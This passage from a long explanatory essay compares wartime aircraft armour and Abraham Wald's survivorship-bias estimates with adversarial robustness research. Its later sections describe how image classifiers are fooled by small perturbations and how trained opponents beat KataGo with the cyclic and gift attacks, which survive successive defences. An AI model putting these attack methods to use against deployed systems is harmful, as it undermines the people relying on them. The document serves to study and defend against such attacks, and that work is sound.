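In 1943 the Soviet air force lost one attack aircraft for every 26 sorties. At that rate, an aircraft had about a one in seven chance of surviving 50 sorties. German fighters shot down about half of the lost aircraft and anti-aircraft guns shot down the rest, so ground fire destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 52 sorties. That is nearly twice the Typhoon's rate at Mortain, although the Il-2 had far more armour.

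The comparison is unfair to the Il-2 because the German columns at Mortain had so few guns. Soviet crews also had orders not to bring ammunition home, so they often attacked the same target several times. If an Il-2 took three times as many hits per sortie as a Typhoon, it could be much tougher and still have the worse record.

We can learn more about the design from the half of the losses that fighters caused. The Il-2 was slow and at first had no tail defence. Ilyushin had planned for a second crew member, and the first prototype had room for one inside the armour, but it was too heavy for its engine. The armour took up weight that might have gone to a gunner. Ilyushin removed the second seat and fitted a more powerful engine, and the Il-2 entered service in 1941 with only a pilot.

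### The gunner outside the shell

Crews at the front put the gunner back themselves by cutting a hole in the fuselage behind the cockpit, hanging a canvas sling across it as a seat, and mounting a heavy machine gun. A factory-built two-seater followed and reached combat in the autumn of 1942. During its service trials, gunners shot down seven German fighters and drove off many others.

But the gunner sat outside the shell, behind its rear wall. His plates were 6 millimetres thick, half the thickness of the best armour around the pilot. They could stop a rifle bullet, but German fighters approaching from behind carried cannon.

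Moving the gunner inside the armoured shell was difficult because the shell was also the structure, so extending it meant redesigning the middle of the aircraft. Steel that far back would also have upset the aircraft's balance. The gunner's position alone added 170 kilograms and moved the centre of gravity towards the tail. It reduced speed by 10 to 20 kilometres an hour and made the aircraft harder to fly. The normal maximum bomb load fell from 600 to 400 kilograms. Ilyushin eventually swept back the outer wings to restore the balance. Some late aircraft had the rear armour plate further back, which gave the gunner a little more shelter, but he still had no armour behind or below him.

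Writers on the Il-2 often repeat that gunners suffered about four times as many casualties as pilots. This is hard to believe as a ratio of deaths. At the 1943 rate, 100 aircraft would be lost in 2,600 sorties. Suppose 60 of the 100 pilots died. Hardly any pilots would have died in aircraft that returned, since somebody had to fly them home, so a four-to-one ratio would mean 240 dead gunners. Each aircraft carried one gunner, so at most 100 of them could have died in the lost aircraft. At least 140 would have died in aircraft that returned, or about one on every 18 flights home. A gunner would then have had less than an even chance of surviving eight sorties.

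The ratio makes more sense if it includes the wounded, or if it covers only crews who got back. Either way, it would show that gunners were more exposed than pilots, but not that they were four times as likely to die. Some of the difference would also come from seating, because the gunner faced backwards and was closest to an attacking fighter, which would have put him in more danger than the pilot even behind equal armour. A count that included single-seat Il-2s would understate the gunners' relative risk, because those aircraft carried only pilots.

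### When the extra weight pays

The invented fighter used earlier to explain the risk formula can put the benefit and the cost together. In ground attack, 15 per cent of its hits came from the directions its armour covered, and its risk per hit was 17.3 per cent. Suppose that new plates halve the chance of a fatal hit from every other direction, from 20 to 10 per cent. The risk per hit becomes

0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.088, or 8.8 per cent.

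That is a large gain, and a small loss of speed would not cancel it. The heavier fighter would have to take almost twice as many hits per sortie before it was as likely to be shot down as the lighter one.

A commander wants to destroy targets, so losses per tonne of bombs dropped may matter more than losses per sortie. If armour halves the bomb load, the squadron has to fly twice as many sorties to drop the same tonnage, which cancels nearly all of the armour's benefit. A two-seat Il-2 with 400 kilograms of bombs needed 250 sorties to deliver 100 tonnes, while a Typhoon with two 1,000-pound bombs needed about 110. The Il-2 therefore had to be less than half as likely to be lost on each sortie to match the Typhoon's losses per tonne.

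Armour explains only part of the difference in load, since the Typhoon also had a more powerful engine. Tonnage is also only a rough measure of effectiveness. From 1943 Il-2s carried 2.5-kilogram bomblets that could pierce a tank's thin roof, and one aircraft could drop nearly 200. Against tanks, these may have been more effective than two large bombs, which could miss.

Ilyushin could apply these lessons in the Il-10, a new aircraft that first flew in April 1944. One of the designers' main aims was to make it faster and more agile near the ground, so that light anti-aircraft guns would hit it less often. Its armour weighed 994 kilograms, about 16 per cent of the loaded aircraft's weight. This was almost the same share as on the first Il-2 prototype, but the designers distributed the armour differently. The thickest steel in the shell was under the engine, while the top of the engine, which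 ground fire seldom struck, had no armour. The gunner now had an armoured wall behind him. The Il-10 reached combat in the middle of April 1945, about three weeks before Germany surrendered.

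## Finding the weak places: Abraham Wald's estimates and live-fire testing

The Il-10's designers left the top of the engine without armour because ground fire seldom struck it. To make such a choice, a designer has to know where shots land and what damage they do. Mechanics can count the holes in an aircraft that comes home, but they can seldom examine one that crashed in enemy territory or in the sea. Analysts who look only at returning aircraft will find few holes in the places where a hit is usually fatal, and may decide that those places are safe. Statisticians call this mistake survivorship bias.

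Abraham Wald worked on the problem during the war as a member of the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Only a few copies of his eight memoranda circulated until the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, reprinted them in 1980. By then analysts had used Wald's method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

### Counting the hits on missing aircraft

Wald assumed that an air force knows how many aircraft went into combat and how many came back with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, so it knows how many are missing. It does not know how many hits the missing aircraft took, or how likely an aircraft is to survive a hit.

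Call the share of all the aircraft that return with exactly i hits aᵢ. Call the chance of surviving the i-th hit, for an aircraft that has survived the earlier ones, qᵢ. Now imagine that the enemy fires dummy bullets, which leave a mark but do no damage, and that a share bᵢ of the aircraft take exactly i hits. With real bullets, an aircraft in that group comes home only if it survives all i hits, so

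aᵢ = bᵢ × q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵢ

Dividing aᵢ by the chain of survival chances gives back bᵢ, the size of the whole group, including the aircraft that went down. Every aircraft belongs to one of these groups unless it took no hits at all. The groups therefore add up to everything except a₀, the share that returned without a hit:

sum over i of aᵢ / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qᵢ) = 1 − a₀

This is one equation with several unknowns, so solving it requires a further assumption. The simplest is that every hit is equally dangerous, which makes all the q's equal. Wald also assumed that enemy hits caused every loss, and that the number of aircraft was large enough to ignore chance variation.

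In Wald's first example, 400 aircraft go into combat and 380 return. The returning shares are 0.80 with no hits, then 0.08, 0.05, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 with one to five hits. The equation becomes

0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

The equation can be solved by trial and error. If q is 0.9, the left side comes to 0.180, which is too small. If q is 0.8, it comes to 0.225, which is too large. At 0.851 it comes to 0.200, so an aircraft has about an 85 per cent chance of surviving a hit. Putting 0.851 back into the equation gives an estimate of how many of the 20 missing aircraft went down on the first hit, how many on the second, and so on.

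| Hits | Aircraft that returned | Estimated size of the group | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 380 | 400 | 20 |

The groups count the hits each aircraft would have taken if the bullets had been dummies, so a missing aircraft in the five-hit group may have been brought down by its first hit. About 12 of the 20 losses were due to the first hit, according to Wald's other formulas.

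The enemy hit 80 aircraft and brought down 20 of them, or 25 per cent, although each hit had a 15 per cent chance of being fatal. RAND's percentages for the P-47 and P-51 are also losses per aircraft hit, so they are higher than the risk per hit.

A second example separates the chance of being hit from the danger of each hit. Here the enemy hits 70 per cent of the aircraft instead of 20 per cent, and the force loses 20 per cent instead of 5. Yet q is 0.87, slightly better than before. A commander who saw only the loss rates might ask for more armour, although losses rose because the aircraft had flown into much heavier fire.

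### How much the assumptions matter

Damage can build up, so an aircraft with two hydraulic systems may survive losing one and crash after losing the other. Wald therefore tried a weaker assumption, that each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before. Under this assumption, the data give only a lower limit for the chance of survival.

| Hits taken | Chance of survival if all hits are equally dangerous | Lowest chance if later hits may be more dangerous |
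|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 72% | 72% |
| 3 | 62% | 52% |
| 4 | 52% | 28% |
| 5 | 45% | 9% |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for one or two hits, but for five hits the estimate could be anything from 9 per cent up. The data are therefore of little use for predicting how a badly damaged aircraft will fare.

Luck also makes these estimates uncertain, even with data from hundreds of aircraft. In a similar example with 500 aircraft and 25 losses, Wald put the chance of surviving a hit between 0.80 and 0.91, with 95 per cent confidence, so the chance that a hit is fatal could be anywhere from 9 to 20 per cent.

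### From the whole aircraft to its parts

To decide where armour should go, a designer needs a separate figure for each part of the aircraft. Suppose the engines receive 27 per cent of all hits. If hits on the engines were no more dangerous than other hits, the engines of returning aircraft would also have 27 per cent of the holes. If they have a smaller share, the missing holes are in aircraft that went down. Wald's formula, which again treats hits as independent of one another, is

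chance of surviving a hit on a part = (part's share of holes in returning aircraft ÷ part's share of all hits) × chance of surviving an average hit

In Wald's example, 359 of 400 aircraft return from a bombing mission with 202 holes between them, and the chance of surviving an average hit is again 0.85. He assumes that each part receives hits in proportion to its area exposed to the guns.

| Part | Share of area | Holes in returning aircraft | Share of holes | Chance that a hit is fatal |
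|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 54 | 27% | 2% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit on an engine is about eight times as likely to bring the aircraft down.

The result depends heavily on the assumed spread of hits. If 20 per cent of the hits had landed on the engines, instead of 27, the chance that an engine hit was fatal would drop from 39 to 18 per cent. When the spread is unknown, Wald's method can still give a worst case for a part by assuming that hits to that part caused every loss.

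The spread also depends on the direction of the fire, which Wald warned can vary from one combat to the next. A change of role enters his calculation by changing the spread. In an invented example, fire from a new direction might put 45 per cent of hits on the engines, 25 per cent on the fuselage, 20 per cent on the fuel system and 10 per cent elsewhere. With the fatal chances in the table unchanged, the average risk per hit would rise from 15 to 22 per cent. This assumes that an engine hit is equally dangerous from every side, which would be wrong if the engine had armour on only one side.

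Wald's last memorandum also takes account of the weapon. He imagined 1,000 aircraft sent on a raid, of which 634 attacked the target and 32 were lost. He assumed that flak came on average from 45° below and ahead, and that fighters fired from straight ahead. The engines made up 9 per cent of the area visible from the flak's angle and 25 per cent of the area visible from straight ahead. The table gives his estimates of the chance that a hit is fatal.

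| Weapon | Forward fuselage | Engines | Fuel system | Rest | Any part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flak | 4.5% | 11.8% | 6.7% | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| 20 mm aircraft cannon | 7.7% | 53.4% | 7.4% | 2.9% | 17.5% |
| 7.9 mm aircraft machine gun | 19.4% | 13.6% | 7.4% | 3.0% | 9.2% |

Flak hits were the least dangerous, but they were so common that flak still caused the most losses. Wald's figures imply that flak brought down about 15 of the 32 aircraft lost, cannon about 11 and machine guns about 6. Cannon hits were the deadliest, but armour that stopped every cannon shell would still have left about two thirds of the losses.

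The highest figure in the table is also one of the least certain, because it rests on seven cannon hits on the engines of returning aircraft. We would expect about 12 based on the visible area. Chance alone would produce a count that low about one time in twenty.

### The picture with the red dots

In a popular story about Wald, officers want to put armour where returning bombers have the most holes, and Wald tells them to put it where there are none. The story usually comes with a picture of a bomber covered in red dots, except on the engines and a few other places.

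The memoranda contain no such conversation and no real combat data. Wald labelled the figures for his big raid "hypothetical", and he grouped the hits by part without giving their exact positions. The picture is modern, and a forum post, *The famous survivorship bias image is a “loose reconstruction”*, points out that engines with no dots would mean that every engine hit was fatal. In Wald's figures, even a 20 mm shell in the engines brought the aircraft down only about half the time. A picture drawn from his example of hits by part would have 39 dots on the engines, spread more thinly than those on the fuselage.

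The advice in the story is also too simple. Wald considered a type of aircraft with two areas, where the returning planes have holes only in the first. Armour on the second area would be very useful if every hit there is fatal, but a waste of weight if nothing ever hits it, and we can't tell which is true from the returning planes.

Wald wrote that his estimates could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". To produce them, an analyst needs a full count of the losses, the likely spread of hits, and at least some damaged aircraft that returned. Wald could count the missing aircraft, but some AI failures leave no record. His estimates also cover only weapons the enemy had already used.

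### What the losses in Southeast Asia revealed

The United States lost far more aircraft in and around Vietnam than its designers had planned for, and kept much better records of them. The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *A Comparative Analysis of USAF Fixed-Wing Aircraft Losses in Southeast Asia Combat* (1977) covers 1962 to 1973, when the Air Force listed 1,676 aircraft as combat losses. Where they could, its analysts recorded the weapon, the distance flown after the hit and the reason for the crash. Half of the crew members who went down were known to have survived, and 39 per cent were rescued. Many survivors could presumably describe what had failed, which is evidence that Wald's method does not use.

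The laboratory found few documented cases of the F-105, a jet fighter-bomber, coming home with terrible damage, although it had a reputation for doing so. About one in four of the F-105s that the enemy hit crashed, and the rest usually had only minor damage. Pilots' stories about the rare F-105 that landed with severe damage made the aircraft sound tougher than it was.

The reputation had some basis, because the F-105 tended to go down slowly. Where the distance was known, only 32 per cent of lost F-105s crashed within five nautical miles of the hit, compared with 58 per cent of lost F-100s, an older fighter. The extra distance helped crews to escape, and 65 per cent of them are known to have survived. But the F-105 had the highest overall loss rate of the nine types the laboratory ranked, at 2.1 per thousand sorties, while the F-4 fighter's rate was 0.7.

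Some of that gap arose because the F-105 flew more than half of its sorties over North Vietnam, where the defences were strongest. When the analysts compared only bombing missions against fixed targets in the same parts of Laos, and counted only losses to ground fire, the F-105 still did worse. The size of the gap changed with each refinement, so the raw loss rates were a poor measure of how vulnerable the two aircraft were.

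The F-100's losses show how much a change of mission can matter. It lost 0.45 aircraft per thousand sorties over South Vietnam, where it mainly supported troops, and 4.3 over North Vietnam. Only about 1 per cent of its sorties were over North Vietnam, but a tenfold difference is too large to be due to chance. When the laboratory compared the F-100 with the F-4, each did better in the kind of mission it usually flew.

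The OV-10A is the closest match to the fighters of 1944. Its designers expected this light observation and attack aircraft to face 7.62 mm bullets from rifles and light machine guns. About half of the crashes with a known cause involved anti-aircraft guns, which fired explosive shells more than 20 mm across. The laboratory called this "a severe mismatch between weapon and aircraft". The threat model was right about the direction of fire but wrong about the weapon, so extra plates of the same thickness would have done little good.

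Threats also changed during the Vietnam War. Surface-to-air missiles and enemy fighters caused 18 per cent of F-4 losses over North Vietnam, including the reconnaissance version, between 1965 and 1970, and 69 per cent between 1971 and 1973. An analyst who applied Wald's method perfectly to the first period would have given a designer the wrong priorities for the second.

### What the Army changed

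In July 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency sent a team to Vietnam to find out how armour could protect the crews of Army aircraft. Later that year the Army began its own study of combat damage to its aircraft, mostly helicopters. No existing armour could stop rifle bullets and was light enough for a helicopter. Lindenmuth (1974), in *Survey of Analyses of Combat Data for U.S. Army Aircraft*, says this was mainly because designers and materials researchers had not recognised the need. Once they did, crews had improvised plates within a few months, and seats and breastplates of a new ceramic armour within a year. Lindenmuth credits the armour with saving hundreds of lives by 1970.

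Many of the other changes involved no armour. The Army fitted fuel and oil tanks that sealed themselves around a bullet hole, and filled the spaces around fuel cells with plastic foam to prevent fires. The oil cooler was a weak point much like the P-51's radiator, so the Army added a bypass that let oil flow past a damaged cooler. It wanted new helicopters to have duplicate hydraulic systems and flight controls, so that one hit could not disable both copies of a system.

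Lindenmuth also describes a gap in the records that is the opposite of survivorship bias. The armed forces recorded crashes but had no regular system for recording when a protective feature saved an aircraft or a life. A bullet that a plate had stopped might leave no trace in the files. This made it hard to measure how much any one improvement had achieved, and a feature that worked well could look like useless weight.

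Collecting the data also took ten years of war. By 1971 most of the sources had stopped providing data, and when Lindenmuth wrote his survey, analysts had worked through only about 35 per cent of what had been collected. He thought analysts should use combat data to check and challenge the results of ground tests, but accepted that testers could gather their data more systematically and at lower cost.

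### Shooting at the aircraft first

In October 1986 Congress made such tests compulsory. Under section 4172 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon system with features to protect its users cannot go beyond low-rate initial production until it has undergone "realistic survivability testing". Testers must fire weapons that the system is likely to meet in combat at a target loaded with the fuel, explosives and other dangerous materials it would carry in battle. The tests focus mainly on casualties among the users. They must come early enough for designers to correct any weakness, and the Secretary of Defense must report the results to Congress.

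Wald could study only the aircraft that returned, so he had to use algebra to estimate how many hits the missing ones had taken. Live-fire testing avoids this problem because testers can fire a shell at an engine and inspect the wreckage.

Because the targets are expensive, though, testers can fire only a few shots at them. If they fire ten shells at an engine and none is fatal, the true chance of a fatal hit could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A test also supplies only half of the risk formula, the danger of a hit on a given part. Somebody still has to forecast how often the enemy will hit that part, and with what.

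The law leaves that forecast to the military. The OV-10A's designers expected 7.62 mm bullets. If testers had fired only those at the aircraft, it might have passed and then met the same heavy guns. The Secretary can also waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The Pentagon may then test separate components and combine the results with computer models and combat data.

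An upgrade needs its own test if it is likely to affect survivability significantly. The rule does not cover an unmodified aircraft that commanders send on a new kind of mission. Under this rule, the P-47 could have moved from escorting bombers to strafing airfields without another test.

Congress partly addressed this in December 2021 by telling the Pentagon to develop digital models and use them to test systems regularly throughout their lives "as threats evolve". It also extended the testing to threats that armour plate could not stop, including cyberattacks, electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

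## Image classifiers and Go programs trained against known attacks

Researchers who defend image classifiers and Go programs have an easier job than live-fire testers. They can run millions of attacks on a copy of the program and state exactly which attacks the defence covers. They can then measure how well the defence works against those attacks and against others.

### Small changes that fool an image classifier

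An image classifier is a program that names what is in a picture. Most are neural networks, whose answers depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on labelled pictures and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the right label a low probability.

An adversarial example is a picture altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still name it correctly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that read handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. A simple one-step attack on the digits cut its accuracy to 6.4 per cent.

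Many defences answered one attack at a time. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of defended models, describes the cycle that followed: researchers trained networks to resist one-step attacks, others developed attacks with several steps, and new defences and new attacks came after those. Mądry and colleagues started by defining a whole class of attacks. For each picture they specified a set of permitted changes, and they looked for the parameters that do best under the worst change in the set:

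minimise over θ: the average over all pictures of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, δ the change, S the set of permitted changes, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the defender chooses θ to make that maximum as small as possible. If the loss stays small for every change in S, no permitted attack can fool the network. Mądry and colleagues trace formulas of this kind back to Abraham Wald, who published papers on statistical decisions in 1939 and 1945, before and after his work on aircraft.

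Nobody can check every change in S, so adversarial training searches for one that is nearly the worst. The computer starts from a random permitted change and works out which small adjustment to each pixel would raise the loss. It makes the adjustments, trims any that go beyond the limit, and repeats this several times. Then it updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered picture.

For the digits, each pixel could change by up to 30 per cent of the range from black to white. The network trained against such changes read 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3 per cent under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. They had less success with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Each colour value could change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The network trained against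 these changes scored 87.3 per cent on unaltered photographs, compared with 95.2 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design. Under attack, it scored 45.8 per cent.

### The permitted set as an armoured cone

The permitted set corresponds to the cones ahead of and behind the fighter where its armour worked. Designers set both boundaries before the attacks came. Mądry and colleagues wanted a set of pictures that look alike to a person. As a first approximation, they limited how much each pixel could change, and they left better measures of similarity to later research.

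The two cones covered about 6 per cent of all directions. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and the permitted set covers at most 16/255 of the range of each. The set's share of all possible pictures is therefore at most (16/255)^3072, a fraction with almost 3,700 zeros after the decimal point. As with the cones, the share alone is a poor guide to the danger. Nearly all possible pictures are meaningless noise, and an attacker wants one that a person would still recognise. The danger depends on how well the network classifies recognisable pictures outside the set.

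On the digits, accuracy fell sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 30 per cent limit used in training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found a likely reason when they examined a similar network. Its first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below the limit. Most pixels in these pictures are black, so changes to them within the limit had no effect on the network, but larger changes to just a few could affect it.

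### Attacks from outside the set

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a broader test in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They trained 48 networks on photographs in 100 classes, using eight kinds of attack, and tested the networks against attacks not used in their training. Two of the eight are standard. The per-pixel attack (L∞) limits how much any one pixel value can change, as in Mądry and colleagues' work. The overall attack (L2) limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it can alter a few values a lot or many values a little.

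The other six were the unforeseen attacks. One limits the sum of all the changes, one warps the picture, and one alters it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The last three add fog, snow or a striped texture, which the attacker adjusts to do the most damage.

Kang and colleagues tested each attack at six strengths and gave each network a score. A score of 100 means that the network matched the best results from networks trained against that attack.

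| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Score against per-pixel attack | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| Per-pixel, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Per-pixel, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Overall, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

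The first two rows favour the defender. Training with a per-pixel limit of 4 tripled the network's average score against attacks that were not used in its training. In this respect adversarial training is better than armour, since a steel plate behind the pilot's seat does not stop a shell from below.

Raising the limit from 4 to 32 improved the score against the per-pixel attack from 72 to 88 but cut the average score against unforeseen attacks by a quarter. A developer who tested only with the per-pixel attack would have thought the defence was improving when it was getting worse, on average, against unforeseen attacks. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell by 13 percentage points.

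Training on the per-pixel and overall attacks together took twice as much computing as training on the overall attack alone, and raised the best unforeseen score only from 50.7 to 50.9. A method called AugMix trains the network on random mixtures of ordinary alterations instead of attacks. It raised the average score of one standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on normal pictures. That gain is much smaller than adversarial training's, but it came with almost no drawbacks.

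These averages depend on which six attacks Kang and colleagues chose, and they can obscure a weakness against a single attack. Training on the overall attack greatly improved the scores against every attack except fog, so an attacker who knew this would use fog.

### Trade-offs between kinds of attack

Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against two attacks and let the attacker choose between them. The first could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a 0–255 scale. The second (L1) limited the total change to 2,000, enough to turn about eight of an image's 3,072 values from fully dark to fully bright.

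The network trained on the per-pixel attack classified 71.0 per cent of the photographs correctly under that attack, but only 16.4 per cent when the attacker could use whichever of the two attacks worked better on each photograph. Under the same conditions, the network trained on both attacks scored 61.1 per cent. Without any trade-off it could have reached 66.2 per cent, which is what the network trained on the total-change attack scored against that attack alone. Training on both therefore left the network about 5 points below the ideal and about 45 points above the network trained only on the per-pixel attack. On these figures, a developer who expects both attacks should train on both.

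The results were similar when the second attack was to turn the photograph by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. When the attacker could choose either attack, the score of the network trained only on the per-pixel attack fell from 71.0 to 8.7 per cent, while the network trained on both scored 65.7 per cent. But a network trained against two attacks separately may still be weak against a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh blended the two, with a smaller turn and smaller pixel changes on the same photograph, the score of the network trained on both fell to 56.0 per cent. On handwritten digits, the blend lowered the score from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent.

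Tramèr and Boneh proved that the trade-off is unavoidable for one simple task, in which a classifier has to guess whether a hidden label is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, which usually equals the label, and many weak clues, which are mostly noise but lean slightly towards the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time. There are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1. The sum of the weak clues averages 200 in the right direction with a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that adds them up is right about 98 per cent of the time.

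An attacker who can shift every clue by up to 0.04 does no harm to a classifier that relies on the strong clue, which stays within 0.04 of +1 or −1. But the same shift can move the average of each weak clue from 0.02 to −0.02, and the classifier that adds them up is then right only about 2 per cent of the time. Another attacker can change the clues by any amounts that total no more than 2. This attacker can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, so the first classifier is always wrong. The same change lowers the sum of the weak clues only from 200 to 198, which hardly affects the second classifier.

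The theorem covers every classifier for this task, however it combines the clues. Averaged over the two attacks, none can be right more than half the time, which a classifier could achieve by always answering +1. Real photographs contain many more clues, and Tramèr and Boneh measured a much milder trade-off on them.

*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) finds the same tension across a larger set of 21 attacks. It starts from a network already trained on the per-pixel attack and measures how further training on each attack affects resistance to the others. Overall, the losses slightly outweigh the gains. Training on small pixel changes improves resistance to most attacks that alter a picture's meaningful features, but training on most of those attacks weakens resistance to small pixel changes.

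### Image defences in 2026

Researchers have made steady progress inside the original permitted set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. At the limit of 8 that Mądry and colleagues used, the most robust CIFAR-10 network classifies 75.28 per cent of photographs correctly under a standard combination of four attacks. The 2017 network managed 45.8 per cent under a single attack. The best network still gets nearly one photograph in four wrong, under a kind of attack that researchers have studied for about a decade.

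It scores 93.6 per cent on unaltered photographs, while the best ordinary network scores 99.5 per cent. The 98 CIFAR-10 networks defended at that limit were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness seldom report this loss, so a company deciding whether to use such a network cannot take it into account.

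Progress on resisting many attacks at once has been slower. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several attacks, new loss functions, larger networks and combinations of networks, and concludes that all of them have brought limited gains. Larger or combined networks also need too much computing power for most practical uses.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest why the problem has lasted so long. They estimated the number of independent ways in which the pictures in a class can vary. For natural photographs of a cat, the number is about 20. For the pictures that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat", it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Those pictures fill so much of the space of possible pictures that a small change can always turn a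 photograph of a truck into one of them. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower numbers, but even the best were far from the human range.

Salvatore and colleagues also point out that every published robustness score is an upper limit. It gives the share of pictures on which the tested attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them.

### How an opponent learned to beat KataGo

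In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. KataGo's strength depends on the amount of search, counted in "visits", and with a few thousand visits per move it plays well above the level of the best humans.

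KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it had practised mainly against an opponent that played the way it did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against an early, weaker version and, as it began to win, moved on to stronger versions that used more search.

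The first successful attack exploited the way a game of Go ends. Players may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game is over when both pass in a row. The opposing program lured KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

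Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo with a fixed rule that stopped it from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The patch worked and barely weakened the program, which won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. They trained a new opponent against the patched KataGo, and it found a different weakness.

In the cyclic attack, the opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds it. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses it all at once. The opponent won 95.7 per cent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72 per cent against the original at 10 million visits, far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

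Amateurs easily beat the opponent at Go. Strong human players have learned to carry out the cyclic attack themselves, and it also works against other top Go programs. Most human players would see that the ring was in danger, but such positions had evidently been too rare in KataGo's games against itself for it to learn to do the same.

### Practice positions

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of the program's practice games from positions based on the cyclic attack, at first 0.08 per cent of them and later a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website.

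Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The original attacker no longer won any games against the defended program, but after further training against it, the attacker won 92 per cent. The retraining took 8 per cent as much computing as the defence, and the attacker still used a slight variation of the same ring.

They also trained an attacker from an early stage, before it had learned the cyclic attack, and it found a new one, the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position blocks the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

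In February 2024 the developer added positions from the gift attack and a new cyclic attacker to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. It won 56 per cent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

A similar sequence occurred with a decoder, a program that finds errors in a quantum computer. In the 2025 paper *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, adversarial training reduced an automated attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent. Successful attacks at the decoder's weakest point fell by 96 per cent. A newly trained attacker then found a weak point that the first attacker had not used.

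### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the original attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and continued alternating for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play normal Go well.

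After each round, KataGo beat nearly all the attackers it had faced before, as long as it used a modest amount of search. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, notes that this resistance did not carry over to new attackers. The last attacker, trained against the final KataGo, won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

An attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds gave a fairer test, because KataGo had never trained against the later tactics of that attacker's ancestors. The attacker won 81 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, with less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defended KataGo. At 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent and further training did not help, so the defence combined with more search did stop this new attack.

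All the attackers from the nine rounds used a ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People can defend against one version about as easily as another, whereas KataGo had to learn to defend against them almost one by one.

### A different kind of network

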